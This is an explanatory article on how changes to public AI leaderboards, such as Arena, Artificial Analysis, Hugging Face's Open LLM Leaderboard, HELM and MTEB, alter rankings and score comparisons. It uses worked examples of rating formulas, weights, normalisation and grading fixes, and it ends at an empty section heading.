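# How changes to public AI leaderboards affect comparisons between models

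## What a leaderboard reports and which parts of it can change

A public AI leaderboard is a web page that ranks AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, by some measure of performance. The organisation that runs it, the operator, decides which models to include, how to test them and how to turn the results into a score. Developers quote leaderboards when they release a model, and buyers and researchers use them to choose between models or to judge how fast the field is advancing. Operators also revise their leaderboards, sometimes in quick succession. In September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released three versions of its index in one week. A revision can change a model's score or rank even though the model has not changed, so anyone comparing two results has to know what the operator changed between them.

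### Averages of tests and tables of votes

Some operators give every model the same tests and average the scores into a composite index using a stated formula. Each test, or component, is a fixed list of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and its weight is the share of the composite score that it contributes. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index uses nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category weighted at 25%. The coding category consists of FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), in which models change the code of open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), in which they carry out tasks on a command line. A model that gains ten points on a test with a 10% weight gains one point on the index, regardless of other models' scores.

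Other operators ask people to vote. The best-known example is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. When Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced the site in *Chatbot Arena*, it had nine models and about 4,700 votes. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the names appear. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

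The share of contests a model wins is a misleading score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a win over a weak opponent counts for as much as a win over a strong one, and that the models do not all face the same opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site deliberately collected extra votes on pairs of similar strength, where the outcome was least certain. This pulls every model's win rate towards one half.

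Arena uses Bradley–Terry ratings instead. These are strength estimates, one for each model, fitted to all the head-to-head results at once. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the estimated probability that a voter prefers A's answer is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the rating formula, two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model odds of 10 to 1. Most of the gaps people argue over are much smaller. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 1217 on Arena and an earlier version of GPT-4 was rated 1153. That 64-point gap means voters would prefer the newer model's answer about 59% of the time.

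Those two figures come from *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. LMSYS also announced a new way of computing the ratings in that update. Until then it had used the Elo method from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players because their skill changes, but most language models stay fixed after release, and LMSYS had a record of every vote. It therefore switched to finding the set of ratings that makes the whole record most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the order of the votes no longer affects the ratings.

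The gap between two models can change because of votes on a third. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, B wins 75 of 100 against C, and A never meets C. The fit puts A 191 points above B and B 191 above C, which predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten. Then 100 visitors compare A with C, and A wins only 75 of those votes. No set of ratings can reproduce all three results, so the new fit is a compromise that puts A 131 points above B. Their gap has shrunk by almost a third without any new votes between them.

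Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 100 to every rating leaves every predicted probability unchanged. To give the scale a zero point, the operator needs to fix the rating of a model or reference group, called an anchor. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks things that models build, sets the average rating at 1000. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fixes one reference rating at zero and cautions that ratings from separately fitted arenas "cannot simply be subtracted".

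Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, led Arena's launch table of May 2023 with a rating of 1169. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which made the site's ranking code public, includes a sample table fitted to a later batch of votes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads that table with 1124. Vicuna's higher rating does not show that it was the better model, because the two ratings come from separate fits. Vicuna's was relative to eight other early chatbots (the nine ratings average 999), and Gemini's is relative to a far stronger field.

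### What an operator can change, and what the change puts at risk

A reader may want to know which of two models ranks higher today, how large the gap between them is, or how a past score compares with a current one. The leaderboard's operator can change the roster (the set of models in the table), the default view and the filters, or the formula and its components, and each kind of change affects these comparisons differently.

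| What changes | Rank today | Size of a gap today | A score then against a score now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roster | Places shift; in a table of votes the order can shift too | Safe in an average of tests; can move in a table of votes | Safe in an average of tests; at risk in a table of votes |
| Default view or filters | Can differ between views, or under a new filter | Can differ between views, or under a new filter | Fails if the two scores come from different views or filters |
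| Formula or components | Can reverse with no change in any model | A point no longer means what it did | Fails unless the operator recomputes the old scores |

The roster is the simplest of these parts in a leaderboard that averages test scores. When a model leaves, the models below it move up one place and the remaining scores don't change. In a leaderboard based on votes, the effect depends on whether the operator keeps the departed model's votes in the fit. A delisted model no longer appears in the table, while a retired model receives no new votes or test runs, even if it still appears. In the example above, if the operator delists C but keeps its votes, A still leads B by 131 points. If the operator also removes C's votes, the lead returns to 191 points.

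Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, measured the effect of such a deletion on real data. They took 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, removed the model with the most influence on the overall order, along with its 6.2% of the votes, and refitted the ranking to the remaining votes. Twenty-eight models changed place, one of them by ten places, and there were five changes to the membership of the top ten. This is close to a worst case, because they chose the model for its influence and deleted its whole record. The same operation on MT-Bench, a much smaller set of comparisons, removed 30% of the votes but did not change any model's place.

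Retiring a model without deleting it is less disruptive, but it still creates a problem. The retired model's rating is based on the opponents and questions of its day, while the models ranked near it continue to be tested on new ones. The Bradley–Terry method can rate two models relative to each other even if they were never compared directly, as it did with A and C, if a chain of contests links them and the votes are a representative sample. Singh and colleagues list both conditions among the assumptions that the ratings depend on.

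The default view is the ranking a visitor sees before changing any settings. Changing the default changes the numbers most people quote, but not the underlying votes or ratings. Arena publishes some tables with style control, which estimates and removes the effect of answer length and formatting on the ratings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena made the rating without style control the default for its table of search-equipped models, because style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently. Someone who copied one score from that table before the change and another after it could have been comparing two different measures under the same heading.

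A filter leaves out some models, votes or prompts, and it has a larger effect than a change of default when it alters the data used to calculate scores. In October 2025 Arena narrowed its definition of a coding prompt to exclude text that merely looked like code, and applied the new rule to past votes too. Ranks and gaps in today's coding table are still fair because the same rule applies to every model, but a coding score recorded in September 2025 came from a different set of prompts. A filter can also apply to only one model. In July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in four tables, using only votes cast on or after 1 July. The changelog mentions no such cut-off for the other models, and a rating based on a few weeks of votes measures something slightly different from one based on many months, even in the same table.

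Changes to the formula or the components do the most damage to comparisons between models. For example, model P might score 80 on one test and 50 on another, while model Q scores 60 and 68. With equal weights, P has 65 and Q has 64, so P leads. If the operator gives the second test 60% of the weight, P has 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62, and Q has 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 68 = 64.8. Q now leads, although neither model's test scores have changed.

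P's lead is 20 − 38w, where w is the weight of the second test. The two models tie when w is about 52.6%, so a shift of less than three percentage points from equal weights can reverse their order. This is possible only because each model scores higher on one of the tests. A composite ranking is therefore most sensitive to the choice of weights when models have similar totals but different strengths.

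Comparing a score from the old version with one from the new version gives a third result. A reader who remembers P's old score of 65 and looks up Q's new score of 64.8 will think P is still slightly ahead, although Q leads by 2.8 points in the current table. The two scores lack comparability, the property that a difference between scores reflects the models and not how they were measured. If only the weights have changed, comparability is easy to restore, since anyone with the component scores can calculate P's total under the new weights. It is harder to restore when one test has replaced another, because the operator has to run the new test on the old models, and some of those may no longer be available.

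Leaderboards based on votes also have formulas that can change. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-to-one chats that it had turned into blind comparisons partway through. Visitors in those chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, so Arena added two terms to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for these biases. It also told readers to expect scores to shift slightly as it added votes from the preceding months.

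This matters for the longest comparison drawn from the site. Arena reports that the average score of the top five text models has risen from just over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. On a consistent scale, a rise of 450 points would mean that the newer leaders beat the older ones at odds of about 13 to 1. But the published series starts under the old Elo method and spans every later revision. The first change, from Elo to Bradley–Terry ratings, probably had little effect, since LMSYS found that the two sets of ratings were very similar. The trend is almost certainly upward, but its exact size depends on how consistent the scale stayed across each change, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

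### Why operators revise at all

If a test never changed, its scores would stay comparable, but it would slowly become useless. One reason is saturation, which happens when the leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. If two leading models score 97 and 98 on a test that makes up a quarter of an index, the test contributes only a quarter of a point to the gap between their index scores, so their order depends almost entirely on the rest of the index.

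One component of the Artificial Analysis index, AA-Briefcase, is a head-to-head rating of office work. To convert the rating into index points, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, and gives it a 15% weight. A model rated 1,500 therefore contributes 7.5 points. Artificial Analysis says it may change the 500 and the 2,000 as models improve, "to maintain meaningful differentiation". If it replaced the 2,000 with 3,000, the same rating would contribute 5 points.

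Contamination is the other long-standing complaint against fixed tests, and Chiang and colleagues named it alongside saturation when they argued for a leaderboard based on votes. It occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about public tests of data analysis. Contamination distorts even comparisons made today, because some models will have seen the questions and others won't. The usual remedy is to replace the questions or keep them private.

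Voters ask new questions every day, so memorised answers are less useful, but training can still target the kinds of questions they ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Some changes to a leaderboard correct mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, or graders that mark good work as bad. In October 2026 Arena found that its rules for spotting an agent's failed commands had counted correct tests and empty searches as failures, and had missed real errors inside chains of commands. It replaced the rules with a language model that judges each command in context. This corrected the grading, but the same update also changed what the score measures. The old score tracked how quickly a model recovered after an error, so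 a model that made no errors earned no credit. The new score counts failures per command. Many models changed position, and because both changes were made together, the new scores alone do not show how much of the movement came from each.

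## 2023 to 2025: Hugging Face and HELM rebuild their tables

From 2023 to 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged test scores for models that anyone can download. Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2024) recall in *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* that it started as an internal project because a research team at the company could not reproduce the scores in other groups' papers. The team decided to test every model on the same questions in the same order. Outsiders soon submitted thousands of models. Clémentine Fourrier, the lead maintainer, said in the Latent Space podcast episode *Benchmarks 201* that startups sometimes thanked her team because a high rank had helped them raise money.

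### Three ways to mark the same test

One of the leaderboard's four original tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects with four options per question. In June 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, then the top model, scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face investigated by running eight models through three programs that all used the same MMLU questions, and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

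The programs worded the prompt slightly differently, but they differed much more in what they counted as an answer. The original MMLU code compares only the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest. HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University, requires the model to write the letter, so a model that writes another word gets the question wrong. The leaderboard used a third program, the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which at that time compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text.

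| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (early 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B leads by 3.9 points under the Harness and comes third under the other two. No fixed correction would convert one column into another, because moving from the original code to the Harness lowers LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points and raises Falcon-7B's by about 10, which narrows the gap between them from 38 points to 14.

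It is not obvious which program was right. Hugging Face considered choosing the one that gave the highest average scores, which would have been the original code. But that code restricts models to four letters, which helps weak models by preventing them from answering with anything else. It also needs probabilities that the companies behind closed models do not always reveal. EleutherAI's contributors eventually rewrote the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. This kept the table consistent, but an MMLU score copied from it in May 2023 was no longer comparable with one copied in August.

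In 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* still listed non-standard prompting by model developers among the reasons published MMLU scores were hard to compare, citing a Google post about Gemini as an example. CRFM, which runs HELM, responded by publishing its own MMLU results with all the prompts and the models' answers.

### DROP, a test that lasted three weeks

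In November 2023 Hugging Face added three tests to the leaderboard: GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems; WinoGrande, in which a model picks the missing word in a sentence; and DROP, in which it reads a paragraph and then counts, sorts or subtracts. Hugging Face ran more than 2,000 existing models on them, so that old and new entries had scores on the same tests. Fourrier (posting as clefourrier, 2023) reported in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* that the ranking of pretrained models hardly changed. Many of the larger fine-tuned models, which developers had trained further for chat or other uses, changed places.

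The DROP scores behind some of those changes were wrong. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including strong ones such as Falcon-180B, while a few, such as Yi-34B, did about as well as their other results suggested. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* traced the low scores to two faults in the scoring code.

The code ended a model's answer at the first full stop, which cut 12.25 to 12. If a model answered 10 and then began generating another practice passage, its output continued to the first full stop in that passage, and the grader counted the extra words against it. Better models added such passages more often because they followed the layout of the examples in the prompt more closely. The grader also failed to recognise a number followed by a line break. In one example, a model correctly answered 10 and then wrote about a census, and the grader found no overlap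 between its answer and the right one.

Fixing only the number recognition would not have helped much. DROP's F1 score combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that the model produced. The model answered the census question correctly, but only one of the seven words scored in its answer counted as correct, so its F1 would have been 2 × (1/7) × 1/(1/7 + 1), or 25 out of 100.

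Hugging Face tried cutting the saved answers at the first line break and scoring them again. The new scores agreed well with the models' other results, but the saved answers still lacked the decimals that the code had cut off, so a proper correction meant running more than half of the examples again. The whole November update had already taken eight years of GPU time by Hugging Face's count (the announcement had said one year), so Hugging Face removed DROP after about three weeks.

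Removing DROP was a post hoc adjustment, a change to a measure made after seeing results and in a way that depends on them. Hugging Face became suspicious because DROP scores did not track the average of the four older tests. That is a risky reason to remove a test, because an operator that dropped every test that disagreed with the others would be left with several tests that measure the same thing. In this case, though, the code had a fault that anyone could check. A user named binhtang had independently found part of it in Mistral-7B's answer to the first question in the dataset. Hugging Face also removed the test for every model, including those that had done well on it.

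Removing DROP still affected the ranking. With seven equally weighted tests, a model that scored 50 on DROP averaged 6 points higher than one that scored 8 and had the same scores on the other six tests. Without DROP, the two models tied. Comparing averages over time was a bigger problem, because the leaderboard's average covered four tests in October 2023, seven in November and six by the end of the year.

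Smaller corrections sometimes appeared in the table before any announcement. The user Weyaxi asked in *About GSM8K Scores* why some models' results were rising sharply, and learned that Hugging Face was re-running about 150 models because a bug had lowered their scores. In June 2024, a fault in the program that assembled the table removed the results for Alibaba's Qwen2 models overnight. Another user in NovNovikov's thread, *What happened with qwen2 ratings?*, had already posted the missing numbers on social media.

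### Hiding merged and flagged models

The leaderboard also had switches that changed which models a visitor saw. One controlled whether the table included models that their owners had deleted or made available only on request. Others hid merged models, made by combining the weights of existing models, and models that users had flagged, for example on suspicion of training on test questions. The switches could be confusing. In the November 2023 thread, someone asked clefourrier why a version of Mistral 7B called Dolphin had gone missing, and she replied that it should still appear with the right box ticked, but that she was looking into it.

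There were good reasons to treat merged models separately. Some had gone through more than twenty rounds of merging and fine-tuning, and Fourrier and colleagues point out that nobody could reconstruct their history once the owner of a parent model had deleted that parent. Several had inherited contamination from parents trained on data that included TruthfulQA or GSM8K questions. People also chose which models to merge by their scores on the leaderboard's tests, which probably raised scores on those tests more than it improved the models.

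If a visitor hid 30 merged models ranked above Llama 3, Llama 3 rose 30 places, although its average score stayed the same. A rank quoted from the table therefore meant little unless the reader knew which models were hidden.

### Version 2 and chance-level normalisation

On 26 June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests. The best models had reached human level on MMLU and two of the others, some had trained on GSM8K or TruthfulQA questions, and MMLU contained wrong answers. GSM8K had a cut-off problem much like DROP's, because the code ended an answer at a colon, which penalised models that explained their working.

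The new tests were MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of MMLU with up to ten options; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; MuSR, a set of long puzzles such as murder mysteries; the hardest level of the MATH competition problems; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows formatting instructions; and BBH, a set of 23 difficult tasks from an earlier collection. Fourrier and colleagues wanted to include more tests, such as DROP, but did not have the computing budget. They also ruled out tests in which another model grades the answers.

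Hugging Face changed the formula as well. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option test gets about 25%, so a raw score of 25% shows no ability at all, while 25% on open-ended mathematics problems shows quite a lot. Version 2 therefore measured each score from the level of chance:

normalised score = 100 × (score − chance level)/(maximum − chance level)

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the example of a model that answers 60% of GPQA's four-option questions correctly. Its normalized score is 100 × (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 46.7. Scores below chance become zero. Normalization did not change MATH and IFEval scores because their chance level is zero.

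Fourrier and colleagues show that normalisation can reverse a ranking. In their example, model A scores 0 on a test with open answers and 52 on a test with two options, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25, so A leads, but only because of the two-option test, on which both models scored close to the 50 expected from guessing. Normalisation changes A's 52 to 4 and B's 40 to 0, so the averages become 2 for A and 5 for B. (The post gives slightly different intermediate figures, but B leads either way.)

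The formula changes the tests' weights. One more correct answer in every hundred adds 1 point on MATH, about 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, 1.33 on GPQA and 2 on a two-option task. In InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024), the maintainer Alina Lozovskaia described this as giving more weight to tests on which models perform close to random, "(harder benchmarks)". That description is not quite accurate, because the extra weight depends on how easy a test is to guess and is the same for low-scoring and high-scoring models. MATH, for example, gained no weight although it was among the hardest of the six tests.

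Some of the chance levels were approximate. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of MMLU-Pro questions have between three and nine options, although the formula assumed ten throughout. A model that guessed would have scored between 0.2 and 4.4 instead of zero, depending on how many options those questions have. The maintainers agreed and hoped to fix it in a later release, then closed the discussion for inactivity. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, another user, recojt, found that the formula similarly assumed five choices for questions that have between two and five. Neither assumption could change the order of models on the test concerned, apart from those at or below the assumed chance level, because every model's score went through the same formula. The effect on the six-test average was small.

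### Which models moved, and why

Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the new table with an average of 43.02, ahead of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67. The published version of Hugging Face's announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, named both among five models from the old top ten that kept fairly stable positions, along with Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, Cohere's Command R+ and Smaug-72B. Models further down moved much more. Latent Space reported shifts of up to 50 places, and *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the largest at 59.

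The hosts of Latent Space thought models most likely fell because they had overfitted to the old tests or trained on their questions. That was surely part of the reason, given what Hugging Face had found in some training sets. But Hugging Face had changed the tests, the formula and much of the evaluation code on the same day, so readers cannot attribute a fall in rank to contamination without checking the scores on each test.

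The changes in rank seem to have had several causes. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, rose because the colon problem in the old code had unfairly given them zero on GSM8K, and they now did respectably on MATH. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA, against 19.67 for its pretrained base model, and this gap lowered its six-test average by about 2.5 points. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge.

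Another group of models had done well on GSM8K but now scored close to zero on MATH. That looks like contamination, and Hugging Face also suggested that chat training made models too wordy to do mathematics well. A third explanation emerged eight months later, when the MATH grader was found to have been rejecting correct answers.

### The regrading of February 2025

To earn a mark on MATH, a model had to end with a set sentence announcing its final answer. Many models instead put the answer in a box, a common convention in mathematical writing, and the grader did not find it. The grader could also misjudge answers it did find, for example by treating 0.333333 as different from 1/3. Hugging Face reported in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) that it had regraded MATH for all 3,751 models submitted to version 2, using a new program that could read these formats.

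The average model gained 61 correct answers out of 1,324 on MATH, or 4.66 points, but the gains were very uneven. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled. MATH made up a sixth of the overall average, so the typical model's overall score rose by less than 0.8 points. A model that went from 15 to 45 on MATH gained 5 points overall, which is most of the gap between first and second place at launch. The top four models overall kept their places, while some lower-ranked models climbed 200 places or more.

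The regrading also weakens the conclusions people drew in 2024 from very low MATH scores. Some models that seemed to have memorised GSM8K, or to have lost mathematical ability in chat training, may have given correct answers in the wrong format. It is hard to say how many without checking the individual answers.

Hugging Face had started investigating MATH because Qwen models scored far below their developer's reported results. An operator that only investigates when a prominent company's models do badly will mostly find errors that hurt prominent companies. Applying the new grader to every model addressed much of that concern, because it corrected the same mistakes for developers who had never complained. But it also left a break in the record, because version 2 averages from January and March 2025 used different marking under the same version number.

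By mid-March 2025 the leaderboard had closed. A Hugging Face employee posting as burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended a list of others, with Chatbot Arena first. burtenshaw explained only that sharing the work among many groups was more sustainable than having one company evaluate every model. One user replied that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their models with everyone else's. Hugging Face says that more than 11,000 models were evaluated over the leaderboard's life, and it keeps both versions as archives. A staff member told Abulaphia in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* that the scores in the version 1 archive are raw. They are therefore on a different scale from the version 2 scores, and they also come from different tests.

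### HELM's mean win rate

Through all these revisions, the Open LLM Leaderboard scored each model without reference to the others. In HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a model's score depended on the other models. HELM's tests reported results in different units, so it ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beat on each test, averaged over all the tests.

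Suppose HELM compares four models on three tests. The order is A, B, C, D on two of the tests and B, C, D, A on the third.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean win rate | With only A and B in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 | |
| D | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 0.11 | |

B leads A by 0.78 to 0.67. If the operator removes C and D, A leads B by 0.67 to 0.33, although no model's answers have changed. A beats B on two of the three tests in both cases. With four models, however, A's one bad test counts as three losses, while B loses only twice in total, both times to A. Removing D alone leaves A and B tied at 0.67.

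The effect grows with the roster. Let k be the number of models that finish below both A and B on the first two tests and between them on the third. A's mean win rate is 2/3 whatever k is, while B's is

(1/3) × (2k/(k + 1) + 1)

That gives B 0.33 when k is 0, 0.67 when k is 1 and 0.78 when k is 2. With ten such models B has 0.94. Anyone able to add entries to a table like this could lift B by submitting slight variants of C, without touching A or B. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where people uploaded near-copies of one another's models by the hundred, the same flood of entries left every existing average alone. (Leaderboards that rely on votes have a roster problem of their own, since a departing model can take its votes with it.)

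Stanford later switched HELM to mean scores, so a model's result no longer depended on which other models were listed. But the operator now has to put all the tests on one scale, and the choice of scale determines how much each test counts. If the models' scores range over 40 points on one test and 4 on another, a simple average will mostly reflect the first test. A win rate avoids this problem by ignoring the size of the gaps, but it also counts a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 30.

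### Borda counts on the MTEB leaderboard

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, is a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or group texts by meaning. Its operators kept a ranking rule much like HELM's old one. *MMTEB* (2025), which extends MTEB to many more languages, ranks models by Borda count, a method from election theory, with each test acting as a voter. A model earns one point for every model it beats on each test, and the model with the most points overall ranks first. *MMTEB* justifies this choice by citing earlier research that found the method more robust for comparing language systems.

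In the four-model example, the Borda count gives B 7 points, A 6, C 4 and D 1. Each total is the model's mean win rate multiplied by nine, because each model faces three opponents on three tests. When there are no ties and every model has taken every test, the Borda count and the mean win rate produce the same order, so removing C and D from an MTEB table would put A ahead of B in the same way. The Borda count is robust to differences of scale between tests, but not to changes in which models are included. *MMTEB* also reports plain averages, which readers can compare with the ranking if they suspect that such a change has affected it.

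*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks, Languages* (2026) takes the scores from the multilingual MTEB table and ranks the models under many different rules and selections of datasets, to measure how much the order depends on each.

### Zhang and Hardt on diversity and stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) show that no formula based only on each test's ranking can avoid the problem completely. They apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. If there are at least three tests and three models, and the tests may rank the models in any order, no such formula can guarantee all three of these conditions: no single test dictates the outcome, a model that beats another on every test also ranks above it in the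 table, and adding or removing models never changes the order of the others. Mean win rate meets the first two conditions but not the third.

One of their examples, with three models and nine tests, shows where the difficulty comes from. The first model beats the second on six tests, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five. These results form a cycle, so any ranking must contradict at least one of them. The first two models tie on mean win rate. Adding a fourth model puts the second ahead of the first, even though each test still ranks the original three as before.

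Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores, and it says nothing about how large the effect is in practice. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of real benchmarks, seven that average scores (including the Open LLM Leaderboard) and eleven that combine rankings (including three versions of HELM). One property is diversity, the degree to which the tests disagree about the order of the models. It runs from 0, when all the tests give the same order, to 1, when the orders look random. With n tests and m models, the formula is

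diversity = 1 − 12S/(n²(m³ − m))

A model's rank total is the sum of its ranks over all the tests, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. In the four-model example, the rank totals are 6, 5, 8 and 11, so S is 21 and the diversity is 0.53.

The other property is sensitivity, the largest change in the final ranking that the researchers could produce with changes they regard as irrelevant. For tables that combine rankings, they added other models. They ranked the top fifth of the models in HELM's accuracy table on their own, then again with the remaining four fifths included, and the order at the top changed considerably. For tables that average scores, they replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which moves every model's score towards chance without changing the order on that test.

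Across all eighteen benchmarks, the more diverse the tests were, meaning the more they disagreed, the more the final ranking moved. Zhang and Hardt compare these benchmarks with two artificial extremes. In the first, all the tests agree and the ranking never moves. In the second, each test ranks the models at random, which makes the benchmark as diverse as possible and very unstable. No real benchmark was more stable than a straight line between the two extremes would predict for its diversity, so one halfway along the diversity scale had at least about half the instability of the random benchmark.

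For tables that average scores, the result depends on treating random answers as an irrelevant change, which an operator could reasonably dispute. In the earlier example, model P scores 80 and 50 on two tests and model Q scores 60 and 68, so P leads by one point on average. Suppose the first test has four options per question and half of its answer key becomes random. P's score on that test drops to 52.5 and Q's to 42.5. P still wins it, but by 10 points instead of 20, and Q now leads by 4 points on average. If only the order of the models on each test matters, the change is irrelevant and the average is unstable. But if the size of the gap also matters, the operator has halved the first test's effective weight, and the ranking should change.

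Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes that moved the ranking most, so their sensitivity figures are also close to worst cases. An ordinary update to the roster would usually move the ranking less. The trade-off still limits what an operator can achieve by choosing tests. Hugging Face picked the version 2 tests to cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following, and found that results on these tests did not always correlate. That variety made the average more informative about models with different strengths, but it also made the ranking depend more on how Hugging Face scaled and weighted each test.

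Developers can exploit the same dependence. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies tables that combine rankings and treats training on a test's data as a form of bribery, in which the developer pays a voter (the test) to move one candidate (the model) up its list. The developer's problem is to choose which tests to train on so that its model comes first.

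## 2023 to 2025: models removed from Chatbot Arena

The effect of removing a model is harder to work out on Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, than in a table that ranks models by how many others they beat, as HELM's once did. By the time a model leaves Chatbot Arena, it has usually taken part in thousands of votes, which can continue to affect the ratings of the remaining models. The size of this effect depends on whether the operator keeps those votes and on its method of calculating ratings, which changed in December 2023.

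### From running updates to one fit over all votes

Until then the site used the Elo method. After each vote, a model's rating changes by

K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a number the operator chooses. With K set at 4, for example, a win over an equally rated model adds 2 points. Later votes gradually reduce the effect of an earlier one, by half after about 120 votes if the opponents' ratings are similar and stay fixed. An old vote therefore has little effect on the rating of a model that is still collecting votes, while a model that stops receiving votes keeps the rating it had after its last one.

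This also made the ratings depend on the order of the votes. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* describes a demonstration in which replaying the same matches in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. LMSYS looked for a value of K that kept the ratings steady but let new models rise quickly. It eventually shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and combined the results.

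In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues replaced the shuffled Elo ratings with a Bradley–Terry fit, which gives every vote equal weight regardless of when it was cast. The ranking hardly changed, probably because shuffling had already given old and new votes equal weight on average. The confidence intervals improved more. They had been too wide under the shuffled Elo ratings, and the new ones showed clearly which models had few votes.

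The fit uses old and new results together, so a model's rating can change after it leaves the site. Suppose model R often beat model S in 2023 and was then removed. If S does well against new models in 2025, the fit raises both S's rating and R's, because R's wins were against a model that is now rated higher. S's old losses to R still count against S. This is reasonable if the models do not change and visitors keep asking similar questions.

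### Retiring a model and delisting it

LMArena, the site's later operator, published a leaderboard policy on 27 May 2025 with separate rules for retiring and delisting models. LMArena may retire a model from voting once it has 3,000 votes and has been superseded in certain ways. It may delist the model one month after the public can no longer use it. A retired model can therefore stay on the leaderboard for a long time with a rating based entirely on old votes.

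On 27 June 2023, OpenAI's service switched from the March version of GPT-4 to the June version, and the March version left the Arena. LMSYS had been counting both as one model, but its new rating method assumed that models don't change, so LMSYS separated them. The March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap at which voters would prefer the March version's answer about 57% of the time.

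Chiang and colleagues offered three possible explanations. Visitors might really have preferred the March version, the visitors or their questions might have changed after June, or the comparison might have been unfair because the March version had never faced the newer models. To find out, LMSYS put the March version back on the site. After about 1,000 new votes, it still had strong win rates against other models.

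With 1,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 11 points, so the test could have shown that a 49-point lead had vanished, but it could not reliably have detected a decline of 10 or 20 points. OpenAI also replaced the March version of GPT-3.5 with a June version, which was rated slightly higher, at 1112 against 1106. If a change in visitors had raised the ratings of older versions in general, the March version of GPT-3.5 should have benefited too. It seems likely that voters did prefer the older GPT-4, although LMSYS could say so with any confidence only because it could still run the model.

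### How many models had stopped playing

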